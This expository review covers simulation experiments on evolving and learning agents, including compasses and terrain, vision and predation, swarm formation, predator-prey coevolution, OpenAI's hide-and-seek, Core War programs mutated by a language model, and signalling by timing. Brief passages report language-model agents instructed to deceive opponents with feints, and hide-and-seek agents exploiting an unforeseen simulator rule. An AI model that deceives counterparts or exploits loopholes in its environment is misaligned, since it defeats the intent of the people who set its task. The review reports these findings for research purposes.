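The simulated agents weren't confined to a line and didn't have to move at random. Even without a compass, an agent can walk straight by repeatedly stepping forward, but it can't choose which straight line to follow. The value of a compass should therefore depend on the shape of the land, and Bejjani and colleagues tested four other terrains at 512 cells a side.

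| Terrain | Compass: foraged inland | Compass: died out | No compass: foraged inland | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Isthmus | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Channel | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Lake | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The island was the easiest place to live without a compass because every straight line across an island ends in water. Bejjani and colleagues point out that walking due east or due west always leads back to water on the island and the isthmus, but that no such simple rule works for the channel or the lake. Two agents on opposite banks of the channel, both facing north and equally thirsty, get the same readings from their compass and internal sensors, yet one should turn left to reach water and the other right.

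Inland foraging still evolved in three of the four channel runs with a compass. One possible reason is that offspring appear directly behind their parents. A family that stayed on one bank for many generations could evolve the correct turn for that bank, so its genome would contain the positional information its sensors don't provide. The experiment didn't test this, and four runs per terrain are too few to explain smaller differences, such as the one between the channel and the lake.

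### Why larger worlds gave steadier results

To check that the effect of world size wasn't a matter of luck, Bejjani and colleagues did 192 more runs on the Beach, 128 of them in 128-cell worlds and 64 in 512-cell worlds, half with a compass and half without. They estimated that populations in the larger worlds died out at about 4% of the rate in the smaller ones, and that a compass had a similarly large effect. Inland foraging appeared at six times the rate in the larger worlds. (A sentence in the paper's main text has foraging appearing sooner in small worlds, which contradicts this analysis.)

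Part of the reason is that a larger population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on", as project leader Aaron Walsman told John in an interview for *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026). More births also mean more mutations, and so more chances of a useful one. Bejjani and colleagues add that a locally successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which gives other kinds of agent time to improve.

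The starting number of agents made little difference. On a 256-cell Beach, populations that began with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps, and those with a compass evolved inland foraging about equally often. Food mattered much more. When Bejjani and colleagues reduced the starting biomass, foraging became less reliable and extinction more common.

Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared four worlds of 512 cells a side, 16 of 256 and 64 of 128, so that each set had the same total area and the same number of agents at the start. When agents had a compass, inland foraging evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. The researchers conclude that averaging can't explain the steadier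 results in larger worlds, and suggest that scale changes the ecological dynamics.

The first conclusion is sound, but there may be a simpler explanation than a change in the dynamics. A 512-cell world has the area of 16 small ones, and its regions are connected. Suppose foraging has a 30% chance of evolving in any one region, independently of the rest. The chance that it evolves in at least one of the 16 is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%, and the successful agents can then move into regions where others have died out, which agents in 16 separate runs can't do. A large world might therefore be more reliable even if every part of it behaved like a small world. Dividing a large world with walls, and then opening gaps in them, would test this.

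No individual run was exactly repeatable at any size. Restarting one with the same random seed could give a different result because the processor sometimes added numbers in a different order, which changed the rounding.

### What vision did to feeding and fighting

For the experiments with vision, Bejjani and colleagues used an "Ocean" world and let agents attack. An attack kills every agent in the 3 × 3 block of cells in front of the attacker, and the attacker can then eat what the victims were carrying. An agent without vision gets the same readings whether the next cell holds food or is empty, and whether or not another agent is in front of it.

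The table gives averages over four runs. The last column, calculated from the population and grid size, gives the kills per attack expected if the agents were scattered at random and attacked without aiming.

| World and sensors | Population | Time moving | Time eating | Time attacking | Kills per attack | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024, vision | 63,198 | 29% | 50% | 1.5% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
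| 1,024, no vision | 22,788 | 43% | 39% | 6.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 512, vision | 16,345 | 26% | 53% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 512, no vision | 7,323 | 42% | 40% | 4.5% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 256, vision | 4,213 | 26% | 54% | 1.4% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 256, no vision | 2,473 | 40% | 44% | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Agents with vision spent less time moving and more time eating, and the largest world supported nearly three times as many of them. The results also varied much less from run to run.

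The evidence on attacks is harder to interpret. Agents with vision attacked less often and killed more per attack, which Bejjani and colleagues take as a sign of specialised predation. But much of the difference in kills per attack comes from crowding. In the largest world, a random attack would kill 0.54 agents in the populations with vision and 0.20 in those without, because the populations with vision were denser. Agents with vision killed about a third more per attack than expected by chance. Agents without vision killed twice as many as expected by chance in the 256-cell worlds, although they couldn't aim. Bejjani and colleagues noticed that agents without vision sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where almost any attack hits another agent. Agents with vision rarely formed clusters and may have avoided one another, in which case they aimed better than this comparison suggests.

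In the largest world, agents with vision attacked less often, but the total number of killings roughly doubled because there were so many more agents. Multiplying the attack rate by the kills per attack gives about 1.1 killings per 100 agents per step with vision and about 1.5 without, so each agent was somewhat safer with vision.

A wider field of view increased the population only up to a point. In 512-cell worlds, the average population was about 7,200 without vision, 10,300 with a 3 × 3 view, and 16,700 with either a 7 × 7 or a 9 × 9 view. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that cells at the edge of the widest view seldom affect an agent's best next action, and that the agent forgets them a moment later.

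### Many patterns from one formula

Changing what agents sense can also change the shape of a group while the designer goes on rewarding the same thing. Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026), in *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*, evolved swarms of 100 simulated agents under 3,024 different conditions. The agents moved at a constant speed in a square whose edges wrapped round, and a small network steered each one using the positions of its nearest neighbours. The experimenters varied four things:

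- the number of nearest neighbours an agent could respond to, κ, from 1 to 9
- its field of view, from a quarter circle to a full circle, in four steps
- the sharpest turn it could make, also in four steps
- the amount of random noise in its steering, in 21 steps

All the combinations together make 9 × 4 × 4 × 21 = 3,024. Every agent's score was its average closeness to its neighbours over time:

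closeness = (1/κ) × Σ (1 / distance to neighbour)

where the sum runs over the κ nearest neighbours. The program also adjusted the scores to keep the controllers diverse.

This score includes no measure of the group's shape or movement. A program sorted the results into 26 recurring classes, including long streams that flowed in one direction, round clusters that stayed in place, and agents spread evenly over the square. It classed 762 runs as disordered. Variety was greatest when agents responded to six neighbours and when noise was low but above the minimum. For field of view and turning, variety was greatest towards the ends of the range, so moderate limits did not always produce the most patterns.

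Giardini and colleagues call it suggestive that six is close to the number of neighbours that birds in real flocks often seem to respond to. The match should be treated cautiously, partly because they did only one run per condition, so some of the variety may be due to chance. Also, κ sets the number of neighbours used in the score as well as the number an agent senses. Suppose that two agents stay half a unit apart, with their next five neighbours five units away. With κ = 1 each scores 2, and with κ = 6 each scores (2 + 5 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.5. An agent with six neighbours, each one unit away, scores 1 in both cases. Pairs therefore score higher than clusters when κ is 1, and lower when κ is 6. Changing κ changes what the same formula rewards, as well as what agents sense. To separate the two effects, the experimenters could vary the number of neighbours an agent senses while always scoring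 it on the same number.

The field of view isn't part of the score, so its effect is easier to attribute to sensing. With a narrow view, an agent at the front of a group gets the same empty reading as one leaving the group behind, so the controller must steer both the same way. Even much poorer sensing can produce an orderly pattern, as it did for the robots that circled with one-bit sensors.

Some of the order didn't require evolution either. Giardini and colleagues also tested random, unevolved controllers. Those whose steering was closer to a simple weighted sum of their inputs produced more orderly groups, as with the evolved ones. A designer who looked only at the evolved swarms would overestimate the effect of selection, as in the box arena, where random robots already drove in circles.

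### Showing agents what their neighbours have

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents get on better when each can see how the others are doing. Their game had 20 language-model agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The agents were prompted rather than evolved, and no program copied the successful ones or changed their prompts between games. The experiment therefore shows how one model reacts to extra information, but not what selection would do with it.

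Each agent owns polluting industry, clean industry and weapons, and has about five neighbours. It can attack one neighbour per turn. The side with more weapons wins, both sides lose as many weapons as the weaker one had, and the winner takes some of the loser's industry. Everyone also depends on a shared stock, the "biosphere", and if it runs out before the 40 turns are over, they all lose. Every turn, each agent uses up

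polluting industry + max(0, weapons − clean industry)

units of the stock. At the start, each agent has 5 units of polluting industry, 10 of clean industry and 5 of weapons, so the 20 agents together consume 100 units a turn, or 4,000 over a whole game if nothing changes. The stock began at between 1,000 and 10,000 units. The agents' prompts falsely told them that clean industry could rebuild it.

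Bhandary and colleagues ran 48 games in which agents saw only their own holdings and 48 in which they also saw their neighbours'. Attacks nearly tripled with the extra information. Average survival was 0.55 in both cases, but the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%, and about twice as many games ended with several agents coexisting.

Of the 48 games without neighbour information, 39 ended in extinction, which the rules count as a loss for everyone. The average survival figure of 0.55 is possible only if it includes agents that no other agent had eliminated when the stock ran out. Neighbour information therefore helped more than the unchanged average suggests, even though it made the agents more aggressive.

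Bhandary and colleagues attribute the rise in attacks to better targeting. An agent that can't see its neighbours' weapons can't tell which neighbours it would defeat and which would defeat it, so attacking is risky. The researchers don't establish why more of the biosphere survived, but under the rules, fighting itself can protect it. Suppose one agent has 20 weapons, its neighbour has 15, and both have 10 units of clean industry. Their weapons use up 10 + 5 = 15 units of the stock every turn. If the first agent attacks the second, each loses 15 weapons, and this consumption falls to zero. Some of the improvement may therefore be a by-product of fighting rather than a result of greater restraint.

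In a separate test, with five games per condition, Bhandary and colleagues told agents how much of the shared stock remained. When the stock started at 10,000 units, agents with this information used the stock less carefully, and the share left at the end fell from 73% to 57%. When the stock started at 2,000, the information reduced the average number of attacks from 284 to 223, but every game still ended in extinction.

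Agents that can sense more do not necessarily cooperate more. Among evolved agents, the unrelated robots had already shown this by foraging worse when they could use their blue lights. An extra sensor reading lets an agent treat two situations differently, such as meeting a well-armed neighbour and meeting a weak one.

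## Other agents as a changing environment

In *coevolution*, each population's success depends on another population that is also evolving, so the behaviour that scores best can change even when the fitness function does not. Suppose a designer scores a predator robot by how quickly it catches its prey. A predator that cuts off fast-moving prey scores well while the prey are fast, but badly once they have evolved to wait and back away. By contrast, the tall creatures that Sims evolved would have covered the same distance by falling over in any generation, because the ground stayed the same.

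### A population that never settles

The target can move even when no new behaviour appears. The *replicator equation* describes a population in which the strategies are fixed and only their shares change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ(x) − φ(x))

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, and x is the list of all the shares. The fitness of strategy i, fᵢ(x), depends on x because an agent's success depends on whom it meets. The average fitness of the population, φ(x), is the sum of xⱼ × fⱼ(x) over all strategies. The left-hand side is the rate at which strategy i's share changes, so that share grows when the strategy's fitness is above average.

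In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Half the population plays rock, 30% plays paper and 20% plays scissors. A rock player beats the 20% who play scissors and loses to the 30% who play paper, so its fitness is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The average fitness is zero because one player's win is another's loss. The table shows the result of applying the equation for one time step of length 1.

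| Strategy | Share | Fitness | Change (share × fitness) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | +0.09 | 0.39 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

Paper spreads because rock is common. The fitness of scissors is paper's share minus rock's, so scissors will recover as soon as paper overtakes rock. This happens in the next step, when paper rises to 0.50 and rock falls to 0.35. Scissors then spread at paper's expense, which eventually lets rock return. If time runs continuously, the product of the three shares stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the population follows a closed loop. With steps as large as the one in the table, it spirals slowly outwards instead, so each strategy becomes rarer at its low point and could die out by chance in a small population.

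No player gets better at rock-paper-scissors here, because the equation changes only the shares of strategies that already exist, whereas mutation can produce new ones. An evolving population could therefore cycle through the same strategies, keep improving, or do some of each.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes how two competing populations can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose that predators intercept fast prey, so prey evolve to wait and dodge. Predators then evolve to creep up on waiting prey, but creeping predators are too slow to catch fast prey, so fast prey return and interception becomes useful again. Populations can easily enter this cycle if each switch in strategy takes only a few mutations. Biologists have found cycles of this kind in side-blotched lizards.

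### Robots that chased and fled

The predator and prey robots that Floreano and Keller describe had the same lopsided distance sensors as the maze robots. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predators. The predators also had a camera with a 36° field of view that could detect a black stick carried by each prey robot. Predators could detect prey up to 100 cm away, while prey could detect predators only within half a centimetre.

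Each predator robot met one prey robot at a time in a square arena. Predators scored more for catching prey sooner, and prey for lasting longer. Each population had 80 members, and every robot faced the best opponent from each of the previous five generations. The experiment consisted of ten simulated runs of 100 generations and three runs of 25 generations with real robots. In both kinds of run, a series of strategies appeared and then disappeared. One simulated run went as follows.

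At first, most of the robots turned on the spot. The prey then evolved to drive fast, which suits a robot that can outrun its pursuer, and the predators evolved to track them by camera and cut them off. The predators became so good at this that they nearly always caught the prey before hitting a wall. Mutations that spoiled wall avoidance therefore did them little harm, and they lost the ability to avoid walls. *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* calls this kind of loss *evolutionary forgetting*, in which useful traits disappear because the current opponents don't select for them.

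When predators were catching nearly all the fast prey, the prey evolved to wait and to reverse when a predator approached. But their sensors covered only part of their bodies, so a predator could still catch them from an uncovered side. A few generations later the prey were fast again, now driving along the walls. The predators then evolved a "spider" strategy of backing against a wall and waiting. The prey's sensors measured reflected infrared light, and a predator reflected less of it than the white walls did, so prey moving at full speed detected the predator too late.

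The prey went back to waiting, but spun quickly on the spot, which made it harder for a predator to reach them from an uncovered side. When a prey robot detected the predator, it reversed away while keeping the side with more sensors facing the predator.

The prey alternated between driving fast and waiting, which looks like a cycle, but the spinning prey had also corrected a weakness in the earlier waiting strategy, so the change may have been progress. To tell which it was, an experimenter would have to test the spinning prey against the earlier predators as well as the current ones.

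Each change in this run makes sense once the previous one is known, but a designer making a prediction before the run would have to guess the whole series correctly. If the designer had a 70% chance of guessing each of five changes, independently of the others, the chance of guessing all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

### Prey that gathered in groups

Predators can also change how prey behave towards one another. Demšar and Lebar Bajec (2017), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviour in an Artificial World*, simulated 100 prey whose genomes were lists of if-then rules, initially random, such as turning left when a neighbour is close on the right. Prey gained a little energy for every step they survived and lost energy for colliding or leaving their living area, but they were not rewarded for staying together. When one died, the program combined the rules of two living prey to make a replacement,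 favouring parents with more energy.

The 16 predators followed a fixed program and did not evolve. Each picked one of four tactics at random: attacking the nearest prey, the most isolated prey, the most central prey or the densest area. Demšar and Lebar Bajec included the last two because they should discourage grouping.

The prey evolved to group in all 20 runs. Their local density, a measure of how crowded each agent's surroundings are, rose from an average of 14 at their random starting positions to 42 once they had settled. In 20 control runs without predators, the prey spread out over the living area and avoided each other, and density fell in all but two runs. Predators, rather than the penalty for leaving the living area, therefore caused the grouping in this simulation.

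The groups took different forms, though. In 11 runs the prey mostly circled an empty centre, in five they travelled in the same direction, and in one they swarmed without a common direction. In the remaining three, they kept switching between these patterns. A designer could have correctly predicted that predators would make prey gather and still been wrong about the form of the groups.

Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012), in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, isolated one possible reason for grouping. A predator may find it harder to catch one animal when others are moving nearby. In their simulation, one predator hunted 50 prey, and both sides evolved. When the predator attacked, its chance of success was

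P = 1 / A

where A is the number of visible prey within 30 units of the target, including the target itself. The predator always caught a lone animal, but succeeded only half the time against one of a pair and a third of the time against one of three. In the control condition, neighbours made no difference to its chance of success.

Olson and colleagues did 180 runs with confusion and 180 without it, each lasting 1,200 generations. Prey evolved to swarm in 70% of the runs with confusion and in none of those without. An average of 34.7 of the 50 prey survived a trial with confusion, compared with 25.5 without it. The swarming prey were attacked more often, but far fewer of the attacks succeeded.

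These results seem to conflict because Demšar and Lebar Bajec's prey grouped even though the predators could not be confused. The level of selection probably explains the difference. Olson and colleagues gave all 50 prey the same genome and scored it on how many survived, so hiding behind a neighbour only changed which copy the predator ate. They chose this design to exclude benefits that come at a neighbour's expense. Demšar and Lebar Bajec's prey competed as individuals, so each one gained if the predator ate another. Confusion is therefore enough to produce swarming, but grouping can also evolve without it.

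Most of the prey that evolved with confusion ignored the predator and responded only to other prey. An observer who examined their controllers would find rules for following neighbours, but no sign that those rules had spread because of the predator. The predators evolved to pick off prey at the edge of a swarm by turning in one direction until prey appeared in the middle of their view, and then moving forward.

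The prey's behaviour also depended on the predator's field of view. When Olson and colleagues narrowed it from 180° to 60°, the prey no longer evolved to swarm, because the predator saw too few other prey near its target to be confused during an attack. At 120°, the prey still evolved to swarm. The prey's own sensors and fitness function were the same throughout.

### Does coevolution make progress?

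A population's scores during a run don't show whether it is improving. If predators and prey improve at the same rate, the average catch takes as long as before, so the scores stay flat, as they would if neither side improved. The biologist Leigh Van Valen compared improving at the same rate as an opponent to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

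*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress. *Local* progress means doing better against current opponents, *historical* progress against opponents from earlier generations, and *global* progress against all possible opponents. No one can test a robot against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress using opponents from later generations or separate runs. A population that cycles through the same strategies can keep making local progress forever without making any global progress.

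Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predators and prey for 150,000 generations, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had stopped after a few hundred. Each population had 80 robots. The researchers saved both populations every 10,000 generations and later tested them against opponents from all the other saved generations. They ran each of three algorithms five times.

In the plain algorithm, every robot faced all 80 current opponents and selection worked as usual. The other two algorithms had an extra step to remove what Simione and Nolfi call opportunistic changes, which help a robot against its current opponents but make it worse against others. For 100 generations at a time, ten robots evolved against ten chosen opponents. The program then tested them against all 80 opponents, including the 70 they had not evolved against, and kept those that did best overall.

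Suppose a predator scores 0.30 against each of 80 opponents, and a mutation raises its score to 0.40 against the ten used in training but lowers it to 0.25 against the other 70. The mutation spreads during training. In a test against all 80, however, the mutated predator averages (10 × 0.40 + 70 × 0.25) / 80 ≈ 0.27, so it ranks below its ancestor, which averages 0.30.

The fuller of the two filtering algorithms also picked training opponents that differed from one another and gave extra credit for doing well against strong ones. Its final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Its final prey scored 0.75 against predators of their own generation and 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000. Historical progress continued to at least generation 130,000 for both predators and prey. Against opponents from the final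 generation, which the earlier robots had never met, predators improved until about generation 80,000 and prey until about 120,000.

The plain algorithm showed no lasting progress of either kind, although its robots kept adapting to their current opponents. With only five runs, the tests could have missed a small improvement, but five were enough to detect progress under both other algorithms. Each robot faced 80 opponents at once, so a shortage of opponents doesn't explain the failure. The plain algorithm lacked opponents that the robots had not been adapting to.

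Simione and Nolfi report that a 1998 experiment tried to prevent forgetting by having robots compete against a collection of past champions. The robots improved against those champions but ended up less effective overall than robots evolved without the collection, because they had adapted to a particular set of old opponents.

Nolfi and Pagliuca retested this with four algorithms and ten runs of each. Three drew opponents from a collection of past champions, and the fourth was a version of the filtering method. All four produced global progress over the whole run, so the older result against collections doesn't always hold. But robots from the three collection-based algorithms sometimes got worse from one stage of the run to the next, while the filtering method produced steady improvement. Its best predators averaged 0.57 against the best prey from all four methods, compared with 0.28 to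 0.42 for predators from the others.

This comparison did not include plain coevolution, so it does not overturn the 2019 finding that plain coevolution showed no lasting progress. The experiments also used a newer evolutionary algorithm and controllers with a different kind of memory, and either may have helped the methods that use collections.

Even the strongest robots had odd weaknesses. One of the best predators from the filtering method did well against a wide range of opponents, but it would start spinning harmlessly on the spot when a certain prey robot moved back and forth in front of it.

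Coevolution can also stall when the contest becomes too one-sided. If every predator catches every prey robot immediately, all the prey get the same score and selection cannot favour any of them over the others, as when too few robots gathered at the lights. Researchers call this *disengagement*. Simione and Nolfi avoided it by adjusting the robots' top speeds so that neither side won all the time. A productive arms race in such an experiment is partly a result of that adjustment.

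### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of agents surprising their designers through competition comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts one neural network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," Baker told Quanta Magazine (*Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*). The work is still relevant here because each side's learning changed the problem the other side had to solve.

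One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers were frozen for the first 96 of 240 time steps. At each later step, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

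The table gives the approximate number of games played before each strategy appeared. The last column combines accounts from Baker and colleagues and Quanta Magazine.

| Strategy | Games played | What the agents did | What the designers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders fled and seekers followed | Predicted |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders locked boxes together as a shelter | Predicted |
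| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers climbed ramps to get over the walls | Not a surprise |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders moved the ramps to the edge and locked them | Not a surprise, but expected to be the last |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers rode on top of boxes into the shelters | A surprise |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders locked every box before building | A surprise |

Seekers still found a way in after the ramps were locked. They dragged an unlocked box up to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. The simulator let an agent push itself along whether or not it was standing on the ground, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it could "surf", moving the box as it moved itself. The designers had written this rule without working out that it allowed surfing. OpenAI admitted that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

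Surf defence also surprised the designers, but predicting it would have taken much less imagination. Once seekers could ride boxes, hiders could respond by locking the boxes, just as they had successfully locked the ramps. The designers' main mistake was to miss one possible move and conclude that the sequence of strategies had ended.

The order of strategies depended on how the agents were trained. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less from game to game, fewer strategies appeared, and hiders sometimes learned to run around with boxes as movable shields. Agents trained with much less data per update never learned ramp defence. The researchers thought the game was unlikely to produce more than six stages in its existing form. The experiment shows that competition can lead agents to several new strategies in turn, but gives little reason to think this would continue indefinitely.

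### Programs that fight for memory

Recent work has returned to selection, with language models supplying the mutations. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), the evolving agents are short programs called "warriors" that play Core War, a game from 1984. The warriors share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and can overwrite any cell, including those that hold an opponent's instructions. If a warrior tries to run a cell that contains only data, that part of the warrior stops. Some warriors scatter such cells through the memory, others search for their opponents, and others survive by making many copies of themselves.

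Living warriors share a fixed reward at every step. In a fight between two warriors, each gets 1 if both survive to the end. If one destroys the other halfway through, the winner gets 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, or 1.5 in total, while the loser gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors, and a program kept the better versions. For 96% of the human programs, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior managed this against only 28% of them, so evolving against a fixed opponent had produced specialists.

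The researchers then changed the set of opponents each round, evolving a new warrior to beat the champions of the earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. They repeated this process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution. On average, later champions could beat or draw with more of these programs.

Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past champions a new warrior had to face. They counted cycles, meaning sets of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Facing up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one led to 77% fewer cycles.

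Yet later Core War champions also became more general when they faced only the latest champion, unlike the robots in Simione and Nolfi's plain algorithm. One possible reason is that every round's search began with copies of all the earlier champions, so a useful strategy could not disappear just because it wasn't needed against the current opponent. The two experiments also differ in length, and a longer Core War experiment might begin to cycle. According to Nolfi and Pagliuca, early coevolution experiments with robots made real progress at first and began to cycle later.

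Kumar and colleagues found that champions from separate runs grew more alike in how well they did against each human-written program, although their code remained as varied as before. They called this result "largely unexpected". Some slowing of change within each run was predictable, because each new champion is a smaller part of the opposition. It makes up half of the opponents in the second round but only a tenth in the tenth round. This does not explain why runs with different starting warriors should move towards similar behaviour. The tendency was weak, though, and showed up only in averages over many runs.

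The behaviour was also partly predictable from the code. Kumar and colleagues used a text-analysis model to convert each warrior's code into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple formula to estimate from those numbers how many human programs the warrior could beat or draw with. On warriors not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for 46% of the variation, which is a good result for a game in which a small change to a program can reverse the outcome of a fight.

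The language model in Core War did not see the results of fights when it edited a warrior. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave language-model agents much more information. Two agents wrote programs to play a game against each other over ten rounds, and each agent read the other's previous program before writing its next one. The programs could also read each other's current code before choosing a move. Because the agents rewrote their own programs instead of waiting for selection to favour better ones, they could respond to a new strategy in a single round.

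The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff cooperatively, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents concentrated on countermeasures. The experiment used one language model, Kimi K2, and ten runs per pairing, so it can't show how often deception would fail elsewhere. But a deceptive program loses some of its advantage when its opponent can read its code before playing.

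## Which solution evolution finds first

A population can miss the best available behaviour even when the fitness function and the opponents stay the same. Fitness affects how fast a behaviour spreads once some agent has it, but not how long it takes for a mutation to produce it. If a worse behaviour is easier for mutation to produce, it may take over first, and the better one may then be unable to spread.

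Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, demonstrated this with biomorphs, the branching line drawings that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate natural selection. Nine whole numbers specify each drawing, and a mutation raises or lowers one of them by 1. In one simulation, populations of 500 started with the same drawing, and only two other drawings were fitter. Mutation produced the less fit of these two about 50 times as often as the fitter one, and no single mutation could turn one into the other.

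The common, less fit drawing usually took over before the rare, fitter one had appeared. Making the rare drawing even fitter did not make it first appear any sooner. It appeared slightly more often when the common drawing had only a small advantage, because the common drawing then spread more slowly and left more time for the rare one to appear. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, had found the same effect in simulated RNA molecules.

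### Signalling by arrival time

In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) gave their agents a signal channel and expected them to use it in a particular way, but none of the 40 populations did.

Each trial had two simulated agents, a sender and a receiver, on a circular track with a nest and five foraging sites, one of which held food. The sender could sense the food when at that site, but the receiver could not sense it at all. Each trial lasted 100 time steps. A pair's score was the share of the last 20 steps that the receiver spent at the food, averaged over five trials with the food at a different site each time.

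The sender could emit a signal of any amplitude from 0 to 1, and the receiver could detect it only while both agents were in the nest. The agents' neural networks had memory, so a receiver could still act on a signal after leaving the nest. A sender could have used a different amplitude for each site, such as 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and Bernard and colleagues expected something of this kind.

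Each population had 1,000 pairs and evolved for 25,000 generations. In a control condition, where receivers always got a signal of zero, the score stayed close to 0.2. Most of those receivers went to the same site every time and were right once in five trials, while the rest moved slowly through all five sites. With signals, the average reached 0.472, so the pairs were clearly communicating. But the strength of the signal hardly depended on where the food was. When the researchers made the strength completely uninformative, the score barely changed, at 0.471.

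The receivers were using time to tell where the food was, since a sender that finds food near the nest can get back sooner. With the dimensions and top speed in this experiment, a sender that set off in one direction at top speed and turned round as soon as it sensed food would re-enter the nest at step 6 if the food was at the first site, step 10 at the second, and step 14 at the third. A receiver waiting in the nest could tell which site had the food from when the signal started, or from how long it lasted while both agents were there.

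Bernard and colleagues tested these two cues separately. Shifting the start of the signal lowered the score significantly in 38 of the 40 populations. Forcing senders to stay in the nest once they had entered it, which made the duration uninformative, lowered the score significantly in 21. Twenty populations were affected by both changes, so 18 relied on the start alone and one on the duration alone. One population showed no significant loss in either test.

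The timing probably began as an accident of the senders' routes. On average, a population's score rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after the senders' timing first varied with the food's location. The senders' return times already contained the information, so they did not need to evolve a message first. Selection could then favour senders whose timing was easier to use.

To prevent the use of timing, the researchers made every sender move at a fixed speed in a fixed direction, so that its timing did not depend on where the food was. All 40 of these populations evolved to use signal strength, and they scored higher than the populations that used timing.

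| Treatment | Average score | Average difference in signal strength between trials |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | about 0.2 | none |
| Senders move freely | 0.472 | 0.005 |
| Senders move at a fixed speed and direction | 0.510 | 0.185 |

Bernard and colleagues conclude that signal strength is the more efficient method. The difference is modest, at about 8% of the score, and fixing the senders' movement may account for part of it. A sender that keeps circling passes the foraging sites without evolving a way to search them, while a sender that moves freely must evolve both a search and a signal. A cleaner test would let the senders move freely but scramble the timing that the receivers detect.

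The populations with fixed senders also took 42 times as many generations to start communicating. Some needed 20 generations and others 5,000. Communication through signal strength is harder to evolve because a sender must vary the strength with the food's location and a receiver must respond to the variation, and neither change helps without the other.

### A race at 42 to 1

Some simple arithmetic shows what this difference in speed could do when both routes are open. Suppose that each population discovers timing at a constant rate of 42 per unit of time and signal strength at a rate of 1. Whenever the first discovery happens, the chance that it is signal strength is

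1 / (42 + 1) = 1/43, or about 2.3%

If signal strength has a 1 in 43 chance of coming first in each run, the chance that it comes first in none of 40 runs is (42/43)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.39, so a result of zero would not be surprising. An experimenter would need 128 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it come first at least once.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that whichever method comes first takes over for good, and that the rates from the two separate treatments still apply when a population can discover either method. It also assumes that the rates are constant. Schaper and Louis give some support for this for a single mutation, because in their model a particular neighbouring genome has the same chance of appearing in every generation. But signal strength seems to need at least two changes, and two successive changes rarely happen very quickly. If signal strength took two equally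 slow steps with the same total average wait, its chance of coming first would fall to (2/44)², or about 1 in 480.

Slow discovery can explain why populations with free senders evolved timing first, but not why they still weren't using signal strength after 25,000 generations. Every population with fixed senders was communicating by about generation 5,000. Something about already communicating by timing must have kept the populations with free senders from evolving the better system.

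### Why the first solution stays

Bernard and colleagues think the likely reason is a *fitness valley*, a stretch of worse intermediate forms between two good ones. A sender that stops using timing confuses receivers that depend on it, and a receiver that ignores timing loses its only information. The robots that marked either food or poison with blue light were stuck in the same way.

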